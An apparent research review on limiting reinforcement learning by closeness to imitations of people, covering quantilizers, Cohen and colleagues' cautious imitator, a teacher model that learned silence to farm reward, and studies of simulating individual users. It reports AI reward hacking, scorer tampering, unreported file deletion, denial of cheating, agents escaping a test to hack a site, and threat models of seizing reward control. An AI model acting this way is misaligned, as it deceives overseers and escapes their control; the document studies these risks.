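*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also depends on what the score leaves out. If the hidden part of the goal can be disastrous but there is a limit to how good it can be, quantilizing gives the best guarantee. If there is a limit to how bad it can be but none to how good, either pure imitation or pure maximising gives a better guarantee than quantilizing. If there is no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee.

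Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and a reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. In all three, the reinforcement learners got high scores but did badly at the real task, and the quantilizers did better at it. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 hopped much better than plain imitation did, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car up a hill and at pinball, the only task the guarantee covered. Carey's quantilizers had to learn from recorded play, so they only approximated the policy in the proof.

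A language model makes this easy to approximate. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests drawing N outputs and returning the best. An output can be returned only if it is among the N draws, so this multiplies its probability by at most N, and taking the best of 100 gives the same limit of 100. With a single draw from a model of good people, the system is very unlikely to take over the world, but it is also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry. Training a model to stay within the cap is harder, and one contributor to a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, called it an open problem.

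### Close to the copy, far from the person

These guarantees all assume that the developer has the trusted policy, but in practice the developer has only a model trained on records of what the person did. Cohen and colleagues use three distributions to show why this difference matters.

Suppose the tenant never makes a false claim in a letter. An imitation trained on her letters makes one in 0.5% of cases, because it can't be certain that she wouldn't. After reinforcement learning, the model also makes a false claim in 0.5% of letters. Then:

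- The tenant's divergence from the imitation is ln(1/0.995), or about 0.005 nats.
- The trained model's divergence from the imitation is zero.
- The trained model's divergence from the tenant is infinite.

As the 0.5% shrinks, the first number approaches zero, but the last stays infinite. Training an imitator on a person's records keeps the person's divergence from the imitator small, and the penalty keeps the trained model's divergence from the imitator small. Neither limits the trained model's divergence from the person, which is what the developer cares about.

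In this example, the model was no worse than the imitation. But if training rewards false claims, a budget of one nat is enough to raise the share of letters containing them from 0.5% to about 30%.

### What an imitator can't rule out

Cohen and colleagues prove that the gap can be much worse in new situations. Their proof uses an idealised imitator, ξ, which assigns a weight to every computer program that could be generating the person's actions. Each program's starting weight is 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so shorter programs count for more, and ξ updates the weights after each of the person's actions. This method is called Solomonoff induction, a theoretical standard for prediction that no real computer can carry out.

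Let E be an event that has never happened before and now does, such as the first time that the system's next action is likely to send an email to the White House. Let U be the score the system is trying to maximise, and h the history so far. Write K(·) for the length of the shortest program that specifies something. For any value v below the best achievable expected score, there is a policy π that scores more than v and satisfies

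D(π‖ξ) < [d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(h))] / log 2.

Here d is a small constant for the code that searches for a good policy, and the last K is the length needed to specify one number used in that search. The formula means that once something simple and unprecedented happens, a system can pursue a near-maximal score with little divergence, no matter how safely the person behaved.

The proof pairs every program that fits the person's behaviour with a modified copy. The copy acts like the original until E happens, then does whatever earns the most reward. Because E has never happened, both programs have made the same predictions, so the data so far give no reason to prefer either one. The copy is only slightly longer. If the extra instructions took 30 bits, it would have at least a billionth of the original's weight. KL divergence depends on the logarithm of that weight, so switching to the copy's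 behaviour would add only about 21 nats in total over the rest of the system's life.

More training data hardly helps. The amount of data doesn't appear in the bound and matters only because simple events that have never happened become scarcer. This happens extremely slowly, since the complexity of the simplest event that has never happened grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

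The theorem is alarming only if getting near-maximal reward is itself dangerous. Cohen and colleagues think this is plausible for a very capable system acting in the real world, which might get the most reward by seizing control of the process that issues it. The theorem shows only that a suitable policy exists, and a weak learner might never find it. A neural network also does not necessarily distribute uncertainty the way Solomonoff induction does.

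A different measure of distance could make things worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues prove that if developers limited this distance, only actions that maximise reward would become more likely, even if the imitation of the person were perfect.

### The teacher who stopped talking

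Cohen and colleagues tested whether something similar happens in a real model by setting up a conversation between a teacher and a student. Mixtral-8x7B, a base model, wrote the student's lines, and a reinforcement learner wrote the teacher's. After each student reply, the learner received a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive a separate program rated the reply. Each episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

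The researchers also limited the learner's divergence from Mixtral. The standard method, a fixed penalty per token, didn't work well. The penalty was either too small to matter once the learner found a high-reward strategy, or so large that the learner learned nothing. The researchers therefore built the learner so that its total divergence over an episode could not exceed a set limit of 10 or 20 nats. They ran three experiments with the 20-nat limit and four with the 10-nat limit, and discarded one of the four because its learner got much less reward than the others.

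With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student soon fell silent too, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. Since an empty exchange uses very few tokens, the teacher could collect this reward again and again. It switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more exchanges. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. Once the transcript showed two people saying nothing, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher used nearly its whole budget switching to silence and only partly succeeded.

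GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 20 nats | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| Base model against 10 nats | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% | 10 nats, 85.7% |

A policy that always did something Mixtral would do once in 22,000 conversations would have a divergence of 10 nats from Mixtral. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. The learner was probably further from the people who wrote Mixtral's training data than from Mixtral.

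When episodes were longer but the total budget stayed fixed, the share of the teacher's turns that were silent stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20, even though the average divergence per token fell. A developer who monitors only that average could miss the effect.

In the experiment, reinforcement learning found a simple behaviour to which the predictor had given a low but nonzero probability. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't test the claim that the highest-scoring policies are usually simple. The reward was also easy to exploit, because the model could earn it by staying silent. But others have seen similar results in work with a more serious purpose. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-7B with reward models that score each step of its reasoning. The failures included empty or nonsensical answers that scored highly, and answers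 that stopped after one step. Changing the reward model eliminated these trivial answers, but Qwen then learned to put its whole solution into one long step.

Tightening the limit can prevent useful learning. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without any penalty exploited its grader 49.8% of the time under its training prompt. A heavy KL penalty suppressed the exploit, mostly by keeping the model from changing. The model's accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the untrained model's, so it lost most of the benefit of training. The paper reports that another penalty, which holds the model close to its original behaviour only under a default prompt, also suppressed the exploit under the training prompt.

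### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' solution is to change the imitator. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages over the explanations it considers plausible, so an action keeps some probability if any of them allows it. Their imitator instead gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation gives it. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. The design builds on earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda.

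To decide which explanations are plausible, the imitator ranks them by weight. It keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the total weight of that explanation and all those above it. Suppose there are three explanations of how the tenant writes, and α is 0.2:

| | Weight | Asks politely | Threatens | Makes a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 0.6 | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Explanation B | 0.3 | 50% | 49% | 1% |
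| Explanation C | 0.1 | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Average of all three | | 59% | 38.7% | 2.3% |
| Lowest of A and B | | 50% | 30% | 0% |

The imitator drops C, because its weight of 0.1 is less than 0.2 times the total of 1. The remaining minimums add up to 80%, so the imitator asks the tenant what to do the other 20% of the time. It never makes false claims, because A rules them out. The averaging imitator would make one in 2.3% of letters, and reinforcement learning could then increase that rate.

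The guarantee follows directly. Let μ be the tenant's true policy and ν the cautious imitator's. If μ is among the explanations the imitator keeps, then ν never gives an action more probability than μ does. For any policy π, therefore,

D(π‖ν) ≥ D(π‖μ),

and a model that stays within a given budget of the imitator must also be within that budget of the tenant herself. If she would never do something, a model with a finite budget can't do it either. Cohen and colleagues sum up the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

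This works only if the imitator keeps the true explanation. It does so at every step with probability at least 1 − δ if α is less than δ times the true explanation's initial weight. If that weight was one in a million and the developer wants to be 99% sure, α must be below one in 100 million. The imitator would then keep far more explanations than in the table, and they would often disagree.

It should ask less often as it learns. The cubes of its probability of asking at each step have a finite sum over all steps, so the probability can't stay at 10%, for example. But it could fall as slowly as one over the square root of the number of steps, which would mean about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

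Nobody can run this imitator yet, because it has to compare an unlimited number of programs, and how to approximate it is an open question. One could train several models and take the lowest probability any of them gives. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every relevant explanation. Five networks trained on the same letters might all make the same mistake. The imitator might also refuse to act so often that it was useless, and any limit that rules out radically inhuman behaviour may also rule out some superhuman achievements. Cohen and colleagues expect its performance to be "decently superhuman" at best.

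The method suits an amplifier that predicts an afternoon's work, since the user is there to answer questions. It suits longer counterfactuals less well, because a user can't reliably say what she would write after a hypothetical year. The guarantee excludes only what she would never do. If she sometimes deletes failing tests, reinforcement learning can still make the model do so more often.

### Does a vaguer starting point lead to cheating sooner?

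Biddulph conjectures that it does, because a vague policy has more "degrees of freedom" for the training to exploit. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives this some support. Suppose cheating starts out a million times less likely than honest work but earns more reward. Cheating becomes more likely than honest work when the difference in reward, divided by β, exceeds ln 1,000,000, or 13.8. If it starts out only a thousand times less likely, the threshold is 6.9. A vague policy that gave cheating more probability at the start would therefore switch to mostly cheating at a smaller difference in reward, for the same β.

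But a vague specification is only one source of that probability. In Cohen and colleagues' example, the tenant never makes false claims, so her policy is definite, but the imitator doesn't know this and still gives false claims some probability. Asking a more precise question about a user therefore doesn't help much if the model is unsure of the answer.

Experiments from 2026 test parts of the conjecture, but not the comparison between an amplifier and an assistant. *SimHack* (2026) finds that how often a model cheats before reinforcement learning doesn't determine how soon cheating takes over. A model that rarely cheats at first may discover an exploit during training and quickly come to rely on it. The same starting model can also begin cheating at very different times depending on the order of the tasks, the learning rate or the number of attempts per task. This counts against any rule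 that predicts cheating from the starting policy alone, but the conjecture could still hold between two models trained in the same way.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) trained eight models on a task with an exploitable reward, and only two learned to exploit it. When models were first trained to imitate examples that included cheating, others learned to exploit the reward too, though Llama 3.1 8B still did not. The starting policy mattered in these experiments because of whether it already included cheating. An amplifier trained on its user's records could therefore learn to exploit rewards if those records contain shortcuts.

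*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) offers the closest comparison of two starting characters. One model had learned a character with assigned rules, and the other a character whose rules were grounded in values. Both then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating. On a coding benchmark whose tests conflict with the task, the model with assigned rules then cheated 52% of the time and the other 13%. After ordinary coding training, without tasks made deliberately easy to cheat on, the model with assigned rules cheated less, at 0.5% against 6.4%. Which character led to more cheating therefore depended on the training. It is also hard to say which character was vaguer, and both were assistants.

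In a direct test, researchers would train one copy of a base model to predict what particular programmers do next and another copy to be a general assistant. They would then give both the same reinforcement learning and count the steps until cheating became common. The copies would need to match in coding ability and in how often they cheated before reinforcement learning. Otherwise, cheating might become common sooner in one copy because of those differences rather than because of how well specified the policies were.

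### How often present agents cheat

Current agents are assistants trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning, and their rates of cheating vary widely. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent told to free up space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report it.

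| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude and Grok come from *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), InternetUA's Ukrainian news report on the tracker.

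The results neither support nor refute the conjecture, because none of the listed models is an amplifier. They show that an assistant can cheat rarely even though its character is vague. The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, and Google's three models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so developers' choices seem to matter a great deal. Even at the lowest rate, 0.8%, an agent would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 everyday tasks if those tasks offered the same temptations.

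Constantin (2026), however, reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. InternetUA also describes a July 2026 incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

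Cheating can also come with other bad behaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) followed a version of o3-mini that learned to cheat on programming tests during reinforcement learning. As training went on, the model became more deceptive about tools and more likely to sabotage oversight, while both behaviours declined in a comparison model. If reward hacking changes a model's broader character, an amplifier that learned to cheat on tests might also predict its user less well in other ways.

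Whether an agent cheats depends on its surroundings as well as its training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. After seeing a teammate's cheat, 94% of agents cheated if it had been accepted, and 34% if an AI reviewer had rejected it. On a new problem with an empty record, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record.

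These agents may have been acting as predictors, since one cheat in the record makes another more likely to follow. The experiments don't settle whether that is the cause, but an amplifier would have to read the same kind of record to work out what its user wants. If a colleague has deleted three failing tests from a shared project, the model may predict that the user will delete the next one, even if she has never deleted a test herself.

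## How well models predict real users

An amplifier has to distinguish its user from the people around her. A model fails to do this if it predicts that a programmer will delete a test because her colleagues deleted theirs. Researchers have measured how well language models make this distinction, and the results depend heavily on what the model has to predict and what the researchers compare it with.

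### Words, replies and finished work

If a tenant has typed "The boiler has been broken since", a model might try to predict her next word, her reply when a chatbot asks how long she has been without heating, or the letter she would eventually send. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the others.

For next words, the usual score is perplexity. If a text has N tokens, a model's perplexity on it is

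exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)),

and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model gave the tokens the person actually wrote a probability of one in ten, taking a geometric average. No model could reach 1, because people don't always choose the same word in the same situation.

Perplexity is a poor score for whole replies because there are many ways to word one. A model with a perplexity of 7.4 gives a typical 20-token message a probability of about four in a billion billion, even if it correctly predicts what the user wants. Researchers therefore use another model to rate how similar the predicted reply is to the real one, classify both by purpose (such as answering a question or correcting a mistake), or ask the user whether the prediction sounds like them.

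Predictions of finished work are harder to score. The user has to do the work without seeing the prediction, and someone then has to decide how close the two must be. The user's own consistency gives a standard. If she wrote a letter again a few weeks later, the two letters would differ, and the model's letter need only be as close to the first as her second one is. Quality is the wrong standard because a model can predict her work less accurately by doing it better, for example by writing a program that passes every test when hers would have failed two.

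### Models trained to write the user's side

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained models to write the user's turns in a conversation instead of the chatbot's. They took WildChat, a collection of nearly 480,000 English conversations between ChatGPT and its users, removed near-duplicates and trained on about 344,000 of the rest. They put all of each person's conversations in the same data split, so no test user appeared in training. GPT-4o wrote a general summary of what the user wanted in each conversation. The models, called UserLMs, learned to write the user's next message from that summary and the conversation so far, and to produce a special marker when the user would leave.

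The larger model, UserLM-8b, had a perplexity of 7.4 on PRISM, a separate set of 8,011 conversations. Its base model scored 40.9, and the assistant version of that base model scored 36.3. Some of UserLM-8b's success comes from the summary, which GPT-4o wrote with access to the user's later messages. Without the summary, UserLM-8b's perplexity doubled to 14.9, though the other two models still did much worse.

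Naous and colleagues also measured six kinds of behaviour, and compared UserLM-8b with ordinary assistants told to play a user:

| | Real users | UserLM-8b | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of opening messages | 94.0 | 94.6 | 66.1 | 74.4 |
| Words copied from the summary (lower is better) | 1.7 | 2.7 | 9.7 | 7.7 |
| Ending the conversation when the user did | – | 63.5 | 15.3 | 1.4 |
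| Looks human to an AI-text detector | 90.2 | 80.2 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Keeps to the user's role | – | 94.0 | 80.2 | 38.9 |
| Keeps to the user's aim | – | 94.7 | 88.7 | 71.0 |

To test whether a model kept to its role, the researchers had the simulated user ask a multiple-choice question and the chatbot reply that it didn't know and would like to be told the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to answer its own question about 61% of the time. To test whether it kept to the user's aim, they had the chatbot suggest talking about something else, and GPT-4o often went along.

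Strong assistants therefore don't automatically make good user simulators. GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o-mini on three of these measures and worse on the other three. Training from an assistant also gave worse results than training from a base model, and the larger assistant was a worse starting point than the smaller one. This fits Nguyen's finding that the Assistant's preferences affect a model's predictions of the user. But the most capable assistant in the comparison was GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

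In a further experiment, simulated users brought 65 mathematics and programming tasks to a GPT-4o assistant. The assistant scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues conclude that assistants do worse with realistic users. That may be true, but UserLM-8b also conveyed less of the necessary information and added far more requirements of its own, such as forbidding the use of a standard function, which make a task harder whether or not a real user would add them. Nobody gave the same tasks to real users, so we can't tell which score is closer to the one the assistant would have got with them.

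### What the user means to do next

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Speaks Louder*, separate what a user's message does from its wording. They sort messages into six kinds: starting a new task, amending the current one, supplying information, correcting the assistant, setting its role or tone, and accepting what it has done. They then train a model, UserIDA, to write messages of a specified kind. It succeeds 86.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for GPT-4o and 62.3% for the best earlier model built to simulate users.

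These figures measure how well the models follow instructions, since each model was told what kind of message the real user sent. The runs without that information are closer to a test of prediction. In those, GPT-4o's message was of the same kind as the real user's 51.2% of the time, compared with 56.3% for the best earlier simulator and 36.7% for UserLM-8b. Messages that start or amend a task make up 81.4% of all labelled messages. If the test messages have the same mix, always guessing the more common of these two kinds would be right at least 40.7% of the time, so even the best of these models is not far ahead of a guess that ignores the conversation.

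UserLM-8b's low score is hard to reconcile with the earlier table. GPT-4o's messages were also closer in meaning to the real ones here, and UserLM-8b's were closer only in style. UserLM-8b may have scored low because the models worked from prompts containing six examples, which is not how it was trained. The two studies also measure different things, since a message can be vague in the way human messages are and still do something that this user would not have done next. UserIDA's score needs some caution too, because the same small model labelled its training data, supplied part of its reward and marked its test.

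### Replaying a coder's session

A recorded session with a coding agent shows only how a real user replied to that agent. If she complained that it committed code too early, the complaint wouldn't apply to a new agent that waited. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, try to recover the reasons behind the replies so that a simulator can apply them to a different agent.

Their system reads the whole recording and builds a list of intents, which are outcomes or information that the user wanted. Each intent has criteria for satisfying it and may have conditions for when it arises. For example, a programmer may want a bug fixed without skipping the failing test, and may ask for a new test only once the fix is in place. After each of the new agent's turns, the simulator:

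1. checks the agent's work against the criteria and conditions;
2. updates the state of each intent, for instance from blocked to open, or from raised to abandoned;
3. chooses which intents to bring up and writes a message in the user's style.

Kim and colleagues tested this on 89 real sessions. A judge model rated how similar each simulated reply was to the real one, from 0 to 100. SWE-WhatIf scored 53.2, and the best competing simulator scored 51.3. When the simulators wrote three replies in a row, the scores fell to 44.9 and 40.4. After the researchers paraphrased the sessions and merged some of the messages, the two simulators scored about the same.

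These scores are low even though both simulators had information that a real predictor would lack. SWE-WhatIf builds its intents from the complete recording, including the replies it then has to produce, and the rival's instructions contain the user's later messages word for word. The scores therefore measure how well a simulator reconstructs a known user, and predicting an unseen session would presumably be harder.

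The recording can't show how the user would have replied to another agent, so Kim and colleagues test this indirectly. They replay each session with one agent that repeats the actions the user objected to and another that avoids them. They score each replay by how much of the user's work gets done, adjusted for how many messages she has to send. If the simulator is good, the second agent should score higher. With SWE-WhatIf, the second agent won 66.3% of comparisons, counting ties as half. With the three rival simulators it won between 50.6% and 55.6%, which could easily be chance. This is good evidence that SWE-WhatIf responds to the agent's behavior, but the test checks only the direction of the change.

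The remaining mistakes matter for an amplifier. In 52% of a sample of its replays, SWE-WhatIf made at least one request that the real user never made, such as to run the checks again. In 96% of replays, the competing method, which followed a script of the user's messages, failed to intervene at some point where the user had.

Sixteen users of coding agents then judged simulations of themselves. They said 49% of the replies sounded like them, 38% partly did and 13% did not. Five found their simulations too formal or wordy, and three found them too insistent. After watching three agents work on the users' own sessions, 14 of the 16 changed how they ranked the agents. This suggests that a simulator can be useful for comparing agents even when only half of its replies sound like the user, though that use tolerates more error than letting it act for the person.

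### Predicting a named person's answers

Surveys make it easier to compare a model with the person, because researchers can ask the same question twice. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI system interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys, played economic games for real money and repeated the main measures two weeks later. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 uses each person's interview and other survey responses to predict her answers.

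On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the model was right 72.8% of the time. Always choosing the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time, and people matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. The model therefore closed about two thirds of the gap between those two baselines. Given only a person's age, gender, race and similar facts, it scored 60.4%, barely better than always choosing the most common answer. Most of the interview added little accuracy, since a random fifth of the transcript gave 67.1% and the full transcript gave 69.4%.

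In the economic games, by contrast, the model's average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. The simulated players stayed closer than the real ones to the choice that earns the most money. People who talk for two hours about their lives and values apparently reveal less about how they will act when money is at stake.

Accuracy can look impressive even when a model captures almost nothing specific to the person. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, cite a set of simulated people, Twin-2K-500, that predicted answers with 71.7% accuracy. That is about 87.7% of the accuracy with which people reproduce their own answers when asked again. But if the predictions were shuffled so that each went to the wrong person, the average answer to every question would stay the same, and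 so would any average difference between two experimental groups. Wang, Hunt and colleagues reconstructed 12 behavioural studies and found that the simulated people could reproduce average effects while giving little information about who differed from the average.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, measure how much of an answer comes from the individual. They split it into four parts:

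answer = average answer to the question + the person's general tendency + her particular response to this question + noise.

A person's general tendency is how high she tends to rate things overall. Her particular responses are specific likes and dislikes, such as liking jazz or disliking coriander more than most people do. Noise is whatever changes when she answers the same question again.

In Twin-2K-500, noise accounts for 38.8% of the variation around the average answer, and no predictor can remove it. General tendencies account for 6.4%, and particular responses for 54.8%. A person's own earlier answer recovers 58% of the variation in particular responses, while the language model recovers about a tenth. When Ahn and colleagues matched its predictions to the wrong people in another dataset, the small correlation between predictions and answers almost vanished, so the model is using some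 information about the person.

They also compared the models with the average answer of the other participants:

| | Model | Average or commonest answer | Same people again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, social survey, accuracy | 72.8 | 59.3 | 79.5 |
| Park and colleagues, economic games, error | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Ahn and colleagues, Twin-2K-500, accuracy | 72.7 | 75.6 | 81.6 |
| Ahn and colleagues, 18 later studies of people from the same pool | 75.8 | 76.9 | – |
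| Ahn and colleagues, political survey | 75.3 | 76.6 | – |
| Ahn and colleagues, 40 social science experiments | 71.4 | 73.3 | – |

The average answer did best in all four of their datasets. It had an advantage, since it used other people's answers to the same question, which the model usually didn't have. This baseline can't be used for a question that no one has answered. But its success means that a model can score in the seventies without distinguishing one person from another. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly finds that when models predict people's personality scores from their writing, most of them stay close to what they would predict for anyone.

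Park and colleagues probably got a better result because the information given to their model closely matched what it had to predict. Their survey asks about politics, religion and family, and the participants had just discussed such topics at length. The model in Twin-2K-500 also did much better on questions about policies than on other questions. Park and colleagues also used a newer model and a different way of scoring, which may explain the better result too. But a newer model alone isn't enough, since GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro explained less of the variation between people than GPT-4.1 did in the 18 later studies.

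Training a model on people's answers can make this worse. In the same 18 studies, training GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers made its predictions nearly as varied as real answers, but less like each person's own. The share of the variation it explained through particular responses fell from 4.3% to 1.7%.

Whether this matters for safety depends on the argument. Cohen and Hutter's defence of imitation relies on what almost nobody would do, so a model of people in general might be enough. Biddulph's case for the amplifier relies on facts about one user. If the model writes what an average tenant would write, those facts no longer determine its output, and its letters may contain threats that the user would never make.

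### The next two minutes on a phone

The economic games suggest that people's answers to surveys are a poor guide to what they will do. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) uses records of behaviour instead. It draws on 1.9 million screenshots from the phones of 20 people over four weeks in 2021, which a model turned into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions.

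Their system, LongNAP, reads a person's last 16 actions and writes reasoning about what she is doing. It uses this reasoning to search its notes on her past behaviour, then revises the reasoning and predicts her next eight actions. In training, another model compares the prediction with what she did to determine the reward. The researchers trained a separate copy for each person on the first two weeks of that person's data and tested it on the fourth week.

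On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, LongNAP scored 0.38 on average. The best of the other methods, Gemini 3.0 Flash with relevant examples from the person's past, scored 0.27. Only 17.1% of LongNAP's predictions reached 0.5, which roughly means the right activity with some details wrong. That share was 25.9% in the 10% of cases where its predictions agreed most with one another. When LongNAP made 20 predictions per case, at least one reached 0.5 in 36.3% of cases. For people it had not trained on, its average was about 0.26, compared with 0.23 for Gemini.

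An average action lasted about 15 seconds, so eight of them cover two minutes. The results are impressive given how many things a person could do next on a phone, but two minutes is much shorter than the afternoon of work in Biddulph's mildest case. All the rival methods were also language models, so the comparison doesn't show how well one could do by assuming that people carry on with whatever they are doing. That assumption would work well for some participants. One used her phone almost entirely to fill in online surveys, and Gemini, with no special training, scored 0.42 at predicting her actions.

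Shaikh and colleagues have also connected LongNAP to a computer-using agent to make SleepWalk, which carries out what it predicts the user would do next. This makes it a working example of Zarncke's delegate. They point out that this won't always help. If someone habitually procrastinates, SleepWalk would delay her work too if it predicted her accurately. Biddulph's condition is that the user acts deliberately, but the recordings aren't limited to deliberate actions, so a model trained on them learns what she does on an ordinary day.

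### Completing only what is predictable

Autocomplete is already a small amplifier. Its designers have to decide how long its suggestions should be, because a long one may contain a choice the user wanted to make herself.

Empower, the method in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, uses a likelihood threshold to decide how many tokens to keep in each training example. The researchers cut a finished program at a random point and keep the tokens its author wrote next, stopping before their cumulative likelihood falls below the threshold.

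Suppose a programmer has just typed "for", and the next tokens in her program are "i", "in", "range" and the number of repetitions. With a threshold of 0.5, the calculation is:

| Token | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| i | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| in | 0.90 | 0.855 |
| range | 0.90 | 0.770 |
| the number of repetitions | 0.30 | 0.231 |

The training example ends after the third token, and the programmer chooses how many times the loop runs. The calculation happens only during this preparation. When it is in use, the assistant relies on what it has learned about where to stop.

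The name comes from empowerment, a measure of how much someone's actions affect what happens later. If a is the next thing the user writes, F the later text and s the text so far, her empowerment is the mutual information between a and F, which is how much knowing one tells us about the other:

I(a; F | s) = H(a | s) − H(a | F, s) ≤ H(a | s).

H(a | s) is the entropy of the user's next action, which measures how uncertain the action is before she takes it. An action that is almost certain can carry almost no information about the future, so she loses little by letting the assistant write it. The assistant can then take her straight to a point where she has a real choice.

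In the simulated tests, one language model played the programmer and another the assistant, on 554 competition problems. The programmer could accept or reject each suggestion and then add up to ten tokens. The assistants had trained on many programs written by the same model that played the programmer. The comparison included untrained assistants, with and without a length limit, and assistants trained to write a fixed or random number of tokens. The table gives the share of problems solved, with a standard error of about one to two percentage points.

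| Programmer | Assistant | With Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 27B | Llama 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 27B | Qwen 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 27B | Qwen 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama 70B | Llama 8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama 70B | Qwen 8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama 70B | Qwen 14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower came first every time, though one of the differences is small enough to be chance. It also came first on a score that subtracts points for how much the programmer had to read and write. The paper's summary gives an average gain of 192% over a trained baseline, which is larger than the full results support. With Gemma as the programmer, the average gain over the assistant trained to write 20 tokens is about 117%. The paper reports no result for a programmer working alone, so readers can rank the assistants but can't tell whether any of them helped.

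The researchers then asked 18 people to solve a Python problem, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One assistant used Empower, and the other was an untrained model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which. Fourteen of the 18 said they would rather use the Empower assistant, and 11 found its suggestions more relevant, though the second result could be due to chance. Participants accepted 8.1% of the Empower assistant's suggestions and 6.2% of the other's. They later deleted 9.6 characters per accepted suggestion from the Empower assistant, compared with 12.9 from the other.

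Empower also made fewer and shorter suggestions, about 208 per person at 44 characters each, compared with 333 at 82 characters for the other assistant. People may have liked Empower because it interrupted them less. Comparing it with an assistant that makes the same number of suggestions at the same length, but stops at arbitrary points, would show whether it matters where Empower stops. The study reports what people preferred and how they edited, but not whether their programs worked.

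### Does predictable text hold no important decision?

The formula has no term for how much a choice matters. Suppose a script asks whether to delete a backup, and the programmer answers yes 99% of the time. The entropy of her answer is

−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits,

so by this measure her answer gives her at most 0.08 bits of influence, whether the backup holds old holiday photographs or a company's only copy of its accounts. An assistant trained with a threshold of 0.5 would learn to write "yes". She may care more about the one case in a hundred than about all the others.

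The opposite mistake, stopping to ask the user about a choice that doesn't matter, does less harm. For example, a variable's name can be very hard to predict but have no effect on what the program does. If an assistant stops there, the user only has to type a word.

Another difficulty is that the probabilities come from a general language model, which may assign a high probability to something this user wouldn't write. If most loops run to the end of a list but this user's has to stop one item early, the likely ending is a bug. The method avoids this during training because it keeps only text that the author wrote, but in use the assistant writes its own continuation, and the user has to notice the error before she accepts it.

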